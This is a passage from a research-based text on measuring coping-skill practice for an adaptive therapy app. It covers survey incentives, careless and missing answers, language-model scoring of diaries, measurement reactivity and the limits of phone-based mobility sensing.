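Researchers usually pay participants, unlike most therapy apps. In *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm*, 83.5 percent of studies offered money, often with a bonus for answering a set share of prompts, such as 80 percent. Henry and colleagues found higher response rates in studies with incentive schemes than in those that paid a flat fee, gave a gift or offered nothing. Higher pay may also make up for a longer survey. In *Implementing real-time assessments of substance use cravings,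 triggers, and mood*, the evening survey had ten more questions than the others but paid more, and people completed it just as often.

Users of the smoking app quitSTART answered few prompts without payment. The app, from the US National Cancer Institute, sends new users 42 prompts about cravings, mood and cigarettes, three a day for two weeks. In early 2018, 59 percent of its ordinary users never answered one. *Impact of Ecological Momentary Assessment Participation on Short-Term Smoking Cessation* (Wiseman, Budenz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 152 adults to receive incentives for answering or to use the app as usual. Incentives raised the average number of completed prompts from 4.7 to 13.3, which is still only about a third of the 42.

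The extra answers did not help people quit in the short term, although each one triggered a supportive message matched to the person's mood and craving. After four weeks, 17.5 percent of the paid group and 36.6 percent of the unpaid group reported not smoking for seven days. Once the analysis adjusted for how often people smoked and whether they used other tobacco, the difference was too uncertain to show that incentives did harm (odds ratio 0.51, 95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.19).

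Paying people to answer a therapy agent's questions may produce more data, but a designer should not expect answering alone to make anyone better. Any payment should be the same for "yes" and "no", because paying more for "yes" will encourage false reports of practice. Drexl and colleagues also warn that people paid to reach a quota may focus on the number of answers and stop reflecting on them.

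### Late, fast and careless answers

People answer faster as they get used to the questions. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone and colleagues, 2026) presents data from 706 adults whose response times fell by 32 percent within a week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Some of this is harmless, because people no longer need to read every word. But in another study the paper cites, the share of extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3 to 8 percent over 49 surveys in seven days. Some studies also found that people skipped more prompts over time, though others did not.

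Careless answers are hard to identify in a short survey. Cook and colleagues counted an answer as careless if it was very close to the person's most common answer. They found that the share of such answers rose between the first and second halves of the studies, while answers became less varied. This rule classed 56 percent of all answers as careless, which must include many honest answers from people whose days were much alike. For example, a woman who truthfully reports no breathing exercise on six evenings out of seven would look careless. Comparing her answering speed with her usual speed is safer, as is including an occasional question whose answer the app already has, such as whether she had a therapy session that day.

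Late answers also tend to be less accurate. Bison, Zhao and Giunchiglia (2024), in *What Impacts the Quality of the User Answers*, studied 158 university students who answered questions about where they were and what they were doing. When the researchers checked whether students were really at home, 9.6 percent of 7,624 answers were wrong. Errors were more common the longer students waited to answer after a notification. Students could also let prompts pile up and answer several at once. A prompt about the last few hours should therefore expire, perhaps after 30 minutes, and the app should store the delay with each answer.

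### Missing answers that bias the count

If people skip questions on the days when they practice less, the estimate of practice will be too high. If answers are missing at random, as when an app crashes now and then for reasons unrelated to the user, the estimate will be less precise but still right on average.

Suppose half of a person's days are easy and half are hard. She practices on 50 percent of easy days and 20 percent of hard days. She answers the prompt on 80 percent of easy days and 40 percent of hard days. Within each kind of day, whether she answers is unrelated to whether she practiced.

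| | Days | Days with practice | Days with an answer | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 60 | 24 |

She practiced on 35 percent of days, but 24 of her 60 answers are "yes", which suggests 40 percent. Counting every missing answer as "no" gives 24 percent, which is even further from the true figure.

If the app has recorded which days were hard, it can correct the estimate by calculating the rate for each kind of day and weighting the two rates by how common those days are, which gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35 percent. Statisticians call such answers "missing at random", a misleading name for gaps that depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, contrast these with gaps that depend on something unrecorded, as when a person ignores mood questions during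 an argument with a spouse.

The correction fails in that second case. Suppose that on hard days she answers 80 percent of the time when she has practiced and 30 percent of the time when she hasn't. She still answers on 20 of the 50 hard days, but now 8 of those answers are "yes". The weighted estimate becomes 45 percent, and nothing in the answers shows that it is wrong.

An agent that learns from such answers can misjudge how its own messages affect practice. With the numbers in the table, a friendly message might double her response rate on hard days without changing what she practices. The share of "yes" answers would then fall from 40 to 35 percent, so the message would appear to discourage practice. If the agent counted blanks as "no", her total of "yes" answers would rise from 24 to 28, and the message would appear to encourage practice.

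In real studies, missed surveys follow patterns. Reiter and Schoedel tried to predict whether people would answer a survey, using more than 25,000 surveys sent to 592 people in Germany and about 400 variables from questionnaires and phone sensors. The most informative variable was how often the person had answered before, followed by whether they were in places such as home or work. Cook and colleagues found that people answered less away from home, where much of behavioral activation happens, so the app could miss the woman's walk because she was out when the prompt arrived.

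Asking in the evening reduces this problem because she is probably home by then. The designer can also pick a small random sample of missed days and ask one short question about each the next morning. If those answers show much less practice than the ones given on time, the missing answers are biasing the count.

### Scoring free text with a language model

Free text used to require human coders, which made it impractical for an agent that needs a result every day, but a language model can now score it. The app sends the model the written definition of each skill, a few human-coded examples and the new answer, and asks for one label per skill from a fixed list, such as "practiced", "tried but stopped", "did not practice", "not mentioned" and "unclear".

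Suppose she writes, "Nearly cancelled on Jo, but she wouldn't ask if she didn't want me there, so I went." The model should mark the walk as practiced because she says she went, and the thought check as practiced because she names evidence against the thought. Breathing should get "not mentioned", because she may have done some and left it out.

The published tests mostly concern depression, so they support the method only indirectly. *Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis* (Ganesan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) examined the depression scores that GPT-4, an older model, gave to pieces of text. The scores correlated at .71 with people's own ratings in 955 samples and at .81 with expert judgments in 209. The approach also seems to pick up more than word choice. Neuroscience News describes research with 467 people in which human and ChatGPT ratings of short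 written answers predicted later changes in depression, while a program that counts words in set categories did not.

An agent needs to follow changes within one person, which is harder. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, 108 adults recorded a video diary every day for two to three weeks, and language models scored the transcripts. Averaged over the whole period, the scores correlated at .61 with people's own ratings. From day to day within the same person, the correlation was .45, so the two measures shared about 20 percent of their variation. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the self-ratings, because adding the models' scores to them improved predictions of clinical interview results.

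Whether someone practiced may be easier to judge than how depressed they are, because people often say directly that they practiced. The designer still has to test the model's labels against those of two people, who should code a few hundred real answers without seeing the model's labels. The comparison should be made separately for each skill. If the two coders often disagree, as Ball and colleagues' coders did on a third of their first batch, the definition of the skill probably needs revising before the model does. If the provider replaces the model, the designer should score the same answers again with the new one, since a change in scoring could look like a change in practice.

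Free text can also give the agent information that no list of answers covers. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, Karine and Marlin (2025) had a language model read a short daily description of how a person was doing and block unsuitable suggestions. If someone wrote that they had twisted an ankle, the model could stop a message that encouraged walking. This improved results in a simulation, but another language model wrote the descriptions, and real users may be vaguer or write nothing.

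A written answer reveals more than a tapped one. A tapped "yes" shows that she did a breathing exercise, while the sentence about Jo reveals a friend's name, a fear of rejection and probably the fact that she is in therapy. Jo never agreed to this disclosure. Removing the name would help only a little, because someone who knows the two women could still recognize them from the details. Courtney and Dunton warn that commercial apps often have terms that researchers can't control and that may let the developer share data with others. Before sending her text to an outside model provider, the designer should find out how long the provider keeps it, who can read it and whether it can become training data, and tell her the answers.

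The app can also collect less. It can ask what kind of thought she had but not who was involved, delete the text once it is labeled, and let her skip the text box without losing credit for practice. Karine and Marlin tested models with as few as 3 billion parameters, a size that some recent phones can run, so her text might not have to leave the phone. But if the tapped answers agree well with the coders, the safest choice is to stop asking her to write the sentence.

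## How measurement changes what people do and report

Suppose the woman's app starts asking every evening whether she did any paced breathing, and over a month her "yes" answers rise from two a week to five. She may be practicing more because she knows the question is coming. She may be practicing as much as before but be tired of answering "no". Or she may now count a slow breath at a red light, which she wouldn't have counted in the first week. The app records the same answers in each case, and an agent that learns from them will attribute the increase to whatever messages it sent that month.

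Stone and colleagues similarly divide reactivity into changes in the behavior, thought or feeling itself and changes in how people report it. They add that repeating a question can alter what it means to people or how they use its answer scale. Several of these changes can happen at once. Telling real change from changed reporting requires a record that does not depend on the person's answers, and few EMA studies have one.

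### When only the answers change

People sometimes report more stress or worry at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. Researchers call this initial elevation. Arslan, Reitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity* that an earlier team found higher scores at the start even when it assigned starting dates at random, which rules out the explanation that people sign up when they feel bad and then recover. Stone and colleagues cite a later study of several thousand college students that found a strong effect, and an analysis of several EMA studies that found little sign of one.

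Arslan and colleagues tested whether initial elevation comes from seeing a particular question for the first time. They used data from 1,345 women who kept an online diary for up to 70 days. The software randomly selected each day's questions about mood, stress and similar states, so different women first saw the same question on different days. When a woman first saw a question made almost no difference to her answers. Initial elevation may therefore come from starting a survey. If so, a therapy app's first reports are more likely to be inflated than answers to a question added in week six. If reports of practice also start high, an agent will record a drop in practice over the first weeks and lower its estimate of how well the messages it sent then worked.

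In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 315 US adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and answered five prompts a day about how active they had been. The researchers randomly assigned each person to report on either the past 120 minutes or the past five. The sensor showed fairly stable activity in both groups, but the 120-minute reports drifted, exceeding the sensor's figure by 15.2 minutes per hour on the first day, 11.9 on the fourth and 13.6 on the seventh. Without the sensor, the early drop in reported activity would have looked like people becoming less active.

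The five-minute reports showed no clear drift, although they exceeded the sensor's figure by even more, about 19 to 20 minutes per hour. Some of that gap arises because people could count light activity that involved no steps. A constant exaggeration does fairly little harm to an agent, because the agent compares one option with another. Drift is worse because it can look like the effect of a message. Questions about coping-skill practice usually have to cover several hours, so they resemble the reports that drifted.

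Answering a question repeatedly can also change how people interpret it. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which people who kept answering questions about anxiety came to use a stricter standard for calling themselves anxious. Therapy could have the same effect on questions about practice, because the therapist is teaching the woman what each skill involves. In week one, she might report checking a thought when she had only told herself to stop being silly. By week six she knows the difference, so her reported practice could fall even as her real practice rises. m-Path's *From Paper to Practice* describes another possibility, that people get better at noticing their inner states. She might then report more upsetting thoughts only because she notices more of them. Including the skill's definition in the question each time would help, as would having a coder compare a few written answers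 from early and late weeks.

### When the question changes the behavior

Asking people about a behavior can make them do more of it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* gives the example that interviewing people about whether they intended to vote changed how likely they were to vote. It adds that reviews consistently find such effects, but they are typically small and vary widely between studies.

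*The observer in the Pocket*, a doctoral thesis (Allmeta, 2026), reprints a 2022 meta-analysis on digital devices that record health behavior as it happens or soon afterwards. The meta-analysis covers 31 studies, 81 percent of them on physical activity, and seven experiments had results that could be pooled. These mostly compared more noticeable monitoring with less noticeable monitoring. For example, some participants wore a pedometer with a readable display while others wore a sealed one. In another design, researchers first described the device as a posture monitor and later revealed that it counted steps. People were more active when the monitoring was more noticeable, by 0.27 standard deviations across all measures of activity and 0.30 for steps alone. If people's daily averages have a standard deviation of 3,300 steps, the difference in steps is about 1,000 a day.

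The effects in individual experiments varied widely around these averages, from very small to large. Half of the 31 studies had fewer than 100 participants. About two-thirds had no comparison condition, so their evidence of reactivity was a change over time, such as a fall in activity after the first days. Participants who tire of the study and leave gaps in their records can produce the same fall.

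Results for other behaviors were mixed. In a smoking study, people who got six prompts a day were about as likely to quit as people who got one. In a drinking study, only hazardous drinkers showed reactivity. Patients with electronic medication monitors took their medicine less regularly after five or six weeks, which suggests reactivity can last much longer than the few days typical of activity studies.

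The review proposes that reactivity is stronger when a behavior is easy to change, when people know someone is measuring them and want to look good, and when the record shows them a gap between what they do and what they want to do. The evidence that ease matters is indirect but plausible. Reactivity appeared in 10 of 15 studies of steps or walking, compared with 2 of 9 studies of more strenuous activity. By this reasoning, measurement is more likely to change the woman's breathing practice, which she can do just before the question arrives, than her walk, which depends on Jo being free.

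Recording a behavior may change it more than seeing the numbers does. Allmeta describes an experiment in which step counts rose significantly only when participants also had to write them in a diary. Answering an evening question about coping skills is more like keeping that diary than wearing a sealed pedometer, so it may also change how much people practice.

*Measurement reactivity in smartphone-based dietary ecological momentary assessment*, a newer study by Allmeta and others, shows how hard such changes are to interpret. For eight days, 82 people, most of them young women, photographed and described what they ate, 2,414 meals in all. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that people would eat more healthily at first and then slip back. Recorded fruit and vegetables fell as predicted, from about 297 grams on the first day to 219 on the last. But recorded snacks, which were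 expected to rise, also fell, and so did the total amount of food. People may simply have recorded less of what they ate as the study went on.

The researchers also expected a steeper fall in fruit and vegetable intake among people who said that recording made them think about their food, but found no clear fall in that group. These people may not have reacted to recording, or thinking about food may have kept their intake higher all week. The study had no unmonitored group, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

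### Emotions and therapy skills

Questions about feelings have less consistent effects. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, randomly assigned 151 students to answer 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Positive mood fell over that time. In interviews, some students described changes in how they regulated their emotions. Students also said they had become more aware of their feelings, but their daily ratings of emotional awareness fell. Perhaps they had come to judge their awareness more strictly, as with the anxiety questions. Both the ratings and the interviews showed few changes in behavior, and asking more questions or asking more often had no consistent effect.

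None of these studies measured how much asking people about paced breathing increases their use of it. The 2022 review covered seven health behaviors, including dental care and smoking, but no therapy skills. Van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* that even reactivity to mood ratings in depression had received little attention, and they described a 12-week randomized trial to study it.

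Checking thoughts needs its own test because answering a question about the skill can involve using it. If the app asks whether a thought bothered the woman and what she did about it, she has to recall the thought, and she may weigh the evidence for the first time while answering. That could help her, but it would not count as a practice event, and her answer alone won't show when she weighed the evidence.

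### Is passive sensing free of reactivity?

Sensors can change behavior even when people answer no questions, because people usually know they are being measured. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* describes pedometers as among the best-documented causes of reactivity, particularly when people can read their own step counts. If the woman's phone shows her daily step total, seeing it may lead her to walk more, even without a message from the agent.

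People can also react to being measured when they aren't shown their numbers. In *Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use*, most children said their phone use had changed "a lot" during a study that tracked it with an app. However, the app sent notifications and staff called to check that it was still installed, so the tracking was not entirely passive. The paper also cites a study in which tracking increased young people's screen time by only about 11 minutes a day. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, people with sensors in their homes knew that researchers might judge their symptoms or what they did in the house, and some said they changed their behavior.

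Familiar devices may cause less reactivity. König, Pasko and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity*, studied 252 US adults who already tracked their steps. Participants copied out their daily totals for the two weeks before they joined and the two weeks after. The average rose from 8,087 to 8,198 steps a day, an increase that could be chance. A message stressing to a randomly chosen group that they would have to report their steps again also made no clear difference.

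People who had walked little before joining (one standard deviation below the mean) added about 620 steps a day, while those equally far above the mean walked about 420 fewer. König and colleagues think that joining motivated the less active people, and that the more active ones felt they were already doing enough. But people tend to return to normal after an unusually inactive or active two weeks anyway. Most participants had already used their trackers for more than a year, so the study could not detect any lasting effect of seeing their own step counts.

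The 2022 review recommends hiding the recorded data from participants and allowing a run-in period of several days to a week. An agent could collect data during the run-in without using those data to learn. Hiding the step count is harder to justify in a therapy app, where the woman may reasonably want to see what her phone records about her.

### Helpful nudge or misplaced credit?

If the evening question gets the woman to do her breathing, she has still practiced, and her therapist may be delighted. Therapists and health programs deliberately use self-monitoring because recording a behavior can help people change it. Allmeta suggests that clinicians treat this reactivity as a nudge that takes no extra effort.

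If the app asks about practice only after giving advice, the question itself may prompt some of the practice. The agent may then attribute that practice to the advice and keep sending advice that does very little. The practice may also stop when the questions do. Someone who breathes slowly because her phone will ask about it at eight may not think to do it before a difficult phone call a year later, when she no longer has the app. Whether to keep the question therefore depends on how much practice it adds and how long that practice lasts, both of which a designer can test.

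### Randomizing the question

Arslan and colleagues recommend routinely randomizing which questions people see and when, so researchers can estimate the effects of asking. A therapy app can randomize its advice and its questions separately, and use some low-burden measure of practice every day.

In the earlier example of the Friday message, the suggestion seemed to add 15 walks per 100 weeks (40 against 25). But suppose the app had asked about the walk only in weeks when it suggested one. To separate the two effects, the designer now randomizes both for each user and each week. Users learn on Monday whether the app will ask about their walk that week, since a surprise question on Saturday night would come too late to affect Saturday's walk. The phone detects walks every week, whether or not the app asks. This table shows invented results for 4,000 weeks, 1,000 for each combination:

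| Weeks with a detected walk | No question | Question | Added by the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 250 | 350 | 100 |
| Suggestion | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| Added by the suggestion | 50 | 50 | |

The suggestion adds only 5 walks per 100 weeks, and the question adds 10. The original comparison was between weeks with both and weeks with neither, so all 15 extra walks were attributed to the suggestion.

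The suggestion's effect may depend on whether people expect a question. If the counts in the suggestion row were 250 and 450, the suggestion would add no walks by itself but 100 when people expected a question. The agent would then have to treat the suggestion and the question as one intervention, and the designer would have to decide whether using both is worth the burden.

The same test can reveal changes in reporting. Suppose that in the 2,000 question weeks, everyone answers, and people report 370 walks without a suggestion and 480 with one, an increase of 110. The phone detects an increase of only 50. If the phone's figure is accurate, more than half of the reported increase is exaggeration, perhaps because people don't like to admit that they ignored a suggestion.

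This reasoning holds only if the phone makes similar errors in all four groups. If it misses the same share of walks in every group, the differences will shrink but the comparison will still be fair. But if people carry their phones more in question weeks, the phone will detect more walks even if people don't take more.

The test also needs a lot of data. If we treat the weeks as independent, 1,000 weeks of each kind would give an estimate of 5 extra walks per 100 weeks from the suggestion, with a margin of error of about 3 either way. With 100 weeks of each kind, the margin would be about 9, too wide to show that the suggestion has any effect. One woman can't provide enough weeks of data, so the designer has to combine data from many users.

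Weekly randomization can miss habits that carry over from a week with questions into a week without them. To find out whether practice lasts, the designer could ask everyone for two months and then stop asking a randomly chosen half. If that half soon walks less than the other, some of the practice depended on being asked. *Feasibility of Real-time Behavior Monitoring Via Mobile Technology in Czech Adults* reports a simpler, non-randomized comparison. Adults aged 50 and over wore fitness bracelets for 12 weeks and answered daily surveys during three eight-day periods. Their activity appeared stable whether or not they were answering surveys, though the analysis was preliminary.

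For breathing, a wearable might provide the record the test needs. For checking thoughts, the designer could ask a random half of users about it every evening for a month, then ask everyone the same question at the end. But that comparison would still rely on self-report, and the group asked every evening would have had a month of practice at answering.

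## Sensing practice with phones and wearables

An app that tries to detect the woman's walk without asking her has two main kinds of raw data, her phone's positions over time and a record of how the phone moves. Neither directly shows that she took a walk with a friend. Software condenses the data into a few numbers a day, called features, and the designer has to decide which of them, if any, count as evidence of practice.

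### From location fixes to daily features

A location fix is a latitude, a longitude and a time, which the phone calculates from satellite signals, Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. Meyerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety Using Smartphone Sensor Features*, recorded one every five minutes, or 288 a day. Software usually discards the least precise fixes and groups those within, say, 100 meters of each other into a cluster, which it treats as one place. It labels the place where the phone spends most nights as home. This is correct for most people, but for someone who works nights, such as a night nurse, it may label the workplace as home.

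The simplest features are the number of places visited in a day and the share of time spent at home. Location entropy measures how evenly a person divides the day among places. If *p*₁ is the share of time at the first place, *p*₂ the share at the second, and so on up to *N* places, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ).

Location entropy is zero if a person stays in one place all day and reaches its maximum, ln *N*, if they spend equal time at each of *N* places. Dividing by ln *N* gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes it easier to compare days with different numbers of places.

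Distance traveled is the sum of the straight-line distances between consecutive location fixes. Another common feature, the radius of gyration, measures how widely the day's positions spread around their center. The phone detects steps with its accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in the phone's motion. Walking makes the signal rise and fall about twice a second, and the software counts the peaks.

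Suppose that on Saturday the woman spends 20 hours at home, two in the park with her friend Jo, one at the supermarket and one at the library. Ignoring travel, her share of time at home is 20/24, or 83 percent. The four places contribute 0.15, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13 to the entropy, for a total of 0.62. If Jo had canceled and the woman had stayed home for those two hours, her home share would have been 92 percent and her entropy 0.34. Both features respond to the walk, but they would respond the same way if she had spent those two hours alone at a shopping mall.

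The example also assumes that the software treats the park as a place. Some software drops location fixes recorded while the phone is moving, so it might detect no place during an hour's loop around a park.

### A study of teenagers in behavioral activation

*Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features track what people do in treatment. The participants were 38 adolescents aged 13 to 18 with anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, who had 12 weekly sessions of behavioral activation. Every other week, they answered two or three phone surveys a day for five days. They rated their feelings and typed what they had just been doing, who they were with, and the most enjoyable and most stressful events since the last survey. Before each session, they also filled in questionnaires about activation, anhedonia and depression.

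GPT-4o scored each set of typed answers from 1, for passive or avoidant behavior, to 5, for very high activity with a strong sense of pleasure, mastery or problem solving. A trained person scored a random quarter of the answers (478) using the same instructions. Their scores agreed well (weighted kappa of 0.77). Fisher and colleagues added phone sensing after the trial had begun, so only 13 participants had sensor data, averaging 148 days each.

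The clearest results compare each teenager with his or her own average:

| Change in the sensor feature | GPT-4o rating that day | Self-reported activation that week | Anhedonia that week | Depression that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more place visited per day | +0.045 | +2.2 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Ten percentage points more time at home | −0.07 | −2.5 | +1.5 | +3.3 |
| One point more on the accelerometer's activity score | +0.18 | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
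| Greater distance from home | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The daily links are tiny, with five extra places in a day corresponding to an increase of less than a quarter of a point in GPT-4o's rating by these estimates. The weekly links are more useful, since an average of one more place a day was associated with a depression score 2.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 60. Distance from home was not useful, but the paper defines it as the average distance in one passage and the maximum in another, so anyone copying the measure would have to choose one definition.

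The study made 30 of these within-person comparisons, using five sensor features and six outcomes, including daily positive and negative mood. One or two would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, but ten did, and eight of those involved places visited or time at home. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although these two features overlap heavily, and one unusual teenager among the 13 could still shift the estimates considerably. Differences between people were mostly unclear, except that those who were generally at home more reported lower activation. Thirteen people are too few to rule out other differences.

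The models related movement to symptoms in the same week, after adjusting for symptoms the week before. This is not a forecast, although the abstract describes the sensor features as having "forecasted" weekly improvement. A teenager may have gone out more because she was already feeling better.

By contrast, a higher text rating went with better mood on the same day but had no clear link with weekly anhedonia or depression. Part of the link with mood comes from the study's design, because GPT-4o was instructed to give credit for pleasure, and the teenagers typed their answers in the same survey in which they rated their feelings. Participants answered 62 percent of surveys in the first two weeks and 52 percent in the last two, so ratings were fewest at the stage when a therapist would want to know whether new habits were lasting. The sensors didn't require survey answers, but only about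 320 of their 1,919 days could be matched with a text rating.

### Older adults and the trouble with averages

*Use of Passive Sensing in Psychotherapy Studies in Late Life* (Lee, Solomonov and colleagues, 2021) uses three case histories to show how a feature that works on average can fail for individuals. The patients were survivors of elder abuse, aged 62 to 69, whose depression improved by at least half over nine weeks. Two had a therapy based on behavioral activation and one was in the comparison group. The researchers chose these patients partly because they carried their phones so reliably, and compared their phone data with their scores on the Behavioral Activation for Depression Scale, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more activation.

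One woman fitted the expected pattern. She walked about 4,000 steps a day, spent time away from home throughout, and her activation score rose from 39 to 114. The man's score peaked at 127 in week six, when he was spending more time at home and more time in conversation. The third patient's score dropped from 98 to 62 in week six, when she was at home less than usual, and recovered to 114 when she was at home more. For these last two patients, rewarding an agent for time away from home would have reinforced the wrong behaviour. However, the comparison was made by eye and used only three questionnaires per patient.

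Five years later, much of the same team studied a larger sample in *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* (Kim, Bein and colleagues, 2026). They followed 75 adults with depression, whose average age was 71. Forty-nine had nine weeks of therapy that included behavioral activation, and 26 were in comparison groups. In the therapy group, people who took more steps between days 46 and 63 improved more in self-reported activation. Steps earlier in treatment were not clearly linked to improvement, and neither was time away from home at any point. Among people in the comparison groups, those who spent more time away from home until about day 49 improved less.

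Kim and colleagues suggest that steps began to matter late because the first weeks of therapy concentrate on education and setting goals, though they call this speculative. There are also statistical reasons for caution. The analysis described nine weeks with a smooth curve that was built from only two estimated numbers and fixed at zero on day one, so the 18 days at the end are not 18 separate findings. Activation rose by an average of only 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 150, which could be chance and is about half of what the researchers consider a meaningful change.

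### Does movement change before mood?

Meyerhoff and colleagues tracked 282 US adults for 16 weeks to see whether changes in movement came before or after changes in depression. When people began visiting fewer or less varied places, their depression tended to worsen afterwards (a correlation of −.17). The link was stronger, at −.36, in a group with high levels of depression, general anxiety and social anxiety. Changes in depression were not followed by changes in movement.

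Meyerhoff and colleagues conclude that movement changes before mood, but the two may have changed together. The sensor data came from the two weeks before each questionnaire, and the questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so both appear to cover much the same days. A correlation of −.17 also accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation.

Unexpectedly, people who spent more time at gyms and other exercise locations later reported more depression. The researchers think a few people had a large influence on this result because most participants never went to such places. A detector for any activity that people rarely do could have the same problem.

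Questionnaire data give some support to the idea that mood improves after activation increases. In a trial with 313 patients, *Explaining the Efficacy of an Internet-Based Behavioral Activation Intervention for Major Depression* (2021) found that self-reported activation helped explain why treatment reduced depression, but that this took about four weeks to appear. An agent that used the next day's mood to judge whether a walk had helped would probably be checking too soon.

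People with depression also differ in which signals change. Lampe, Collins and Lee (2026), in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*, collected 90 days of phone and wearable data from 297 people and found two or three profiles. One large group had moderate, fairly stable levels on every measure. The others slept less, were awake more at night, had less variable heart rates and had less social contact. Sleep, heart rate variability and social contact separated the groups best, so tracking only movement would miss much of the difference. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how any of these people behave when they are well.

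### Models that fail on new people

A detector has to work for people whose data the designer has never seen, but many depression models do not. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students at a US university, for ten weeks in each of four years. They tested how well 18 algorithms could use the previous four weeks of data to detect whether a student had at least mild depressive symptoms. They scored the algorithms by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.50.

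The best algorithm scored 0.69 when it was trained on earlier weeks of the same students' data. It scored 0.50 when it was trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth. The highest score any algorithm reached on that harder test was 0.55.

Daily step counts in the two pandemic years were almost half those of the years before, so a student who followed the restrictions in 2020 would have looked withdrawn by the standards of 2019. A simple model could identify the year of a day's data correctly 91 percent of the time. The features most closely related to depression, such as sleep duration, had correlations with it of only a little above .1. When the signal is this weak, an algorithm can easily learn patterns specific to one group of students instead.

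Later work has improved on this, mostly by using language models. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a person's data in words and then predict symptoms from the description alone. They expected descriptions such as "more withdrawn than usual" to carry over to new people better than raw numbers do. On data from years left out of training, the model's average error for depression was 3.2 to 9.6 percent lower than that of strong conventional models.

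In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model without training it for the task. They prompted it separately to interpret changes in sleep, activity, mobility and phone use, then used further prompts to combine the results into a judgment that symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened. For depression in 124 GLOBEM participants, balanced accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the best trained model and 0.33 for guessing. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.55 from the original benchmark because the task has three possible answers and the system also received each student's earlier questionnaire score. By macro F1, which also weights the three answers equally, the system led by only 0.46 to 0.44, and for anxiety it was barely ahead. Ji and colleagues also kept only questionnaires preceded by 14 complete days of sensor data, which a therapy app could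 not count on.

### Letting a language model query the data

In *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), a language model selected which phone data to examine, instead of receiving a fixed summary that presents the same measures every time, whether or not they matter that day. The model had eight tools for querying the data, including one that compared a reading with the person's own baseline and one that found similar past days. For each of 4,112 surveys completed by 50 cancer survivors, it predicted, among other things, whether the person wanted to change how they felt and whether they were available for support.

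Across four such predictions, the model with tools had an average balanced accuracy of 0.64 without that moment's diary entry and 0.73 with it. A model that received a fixed summary in a single prompt scored 0.52 without the entry and 0.60 with it. The model with tools also had access to more information, so its higher accuracy may not come from being free to investigate. The diary entry helped most with predicting feelings. It raised accuracy for wanting to change an emotion from 0.65 to 0.74, but for availability only from 0.71 to 0.72.

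None of this detects practice, but it may help detect when practice is needed, which matters if the designer counts only skills "used when needed". If the data suggested that the woman was upset and free to talk, the app could ask about her breathing then. But even when Wang and colleagues left out the current diary, they gave the model people's earlier survey answers, and they tested it only at moments when people had responded. Each prediction also took 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of a novel, which is a lot of computation to decide whether to send one question.

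### Why mobility is not activation

Two other invented days offer a comparison with the woman's Saturday. On Tuesday she commutes to the office and stops at the supermarket. On Sunday she stays in all day but makes a planned call to an old friend she has been avoiding since she became depressed.

| | Tuesday: office and supermarket | Saturday: walk with Jo | Sunday: planned call from home |
|---|---|---|---|
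| Places | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Time at home | 58% | 83% | 100% |
| Location entropy | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Distance traveled | 25 km | 6 km | 0 km |
| Planned activities done | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tuesday looks like her most active day on every feature except the number of places. Sunday looks like complete withdrawal, although the call may have been the hardest thing she did all week. Comparing each Tuesday with her usual Tuesdays would remove most of the commute's effect but would not reveal the call.

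Location data don't show whether an activity was rewarding or meaningful to the person. *A behavioral activation mobile application for depression among Korean young adults* (2026), a pilot study, found that the strongest predictor of improvement was taking part in activities that users rated as pleasant. Leaving the house can even be avoidance, the opposite of activation. For example, someone who drives around all evening to put off a difficult conversation would get a high mobility score.

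Mobility does carry some information, as the teenagers' results show. Number of places and time at home may have done better than distance in that study because a long bus ride to school adds kilometers but no activity the teenager chose. A therapist might well find a weekly chart of time at home useful, because she can ask about it. An agent that tries to improve the same number will favor errands over friendships, because errands are easier to arrange.

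### Checking one planned activity

The designer can have the phone check only for a planned activity and ignore the rest of the week. If the plan is to meet Jo at the park gate at 11 on Saturday, the phone can check whether it was near the gate between 10:30 and 11:30 and whether it recorded at least 15 minutes of walking in the following hour and a half.

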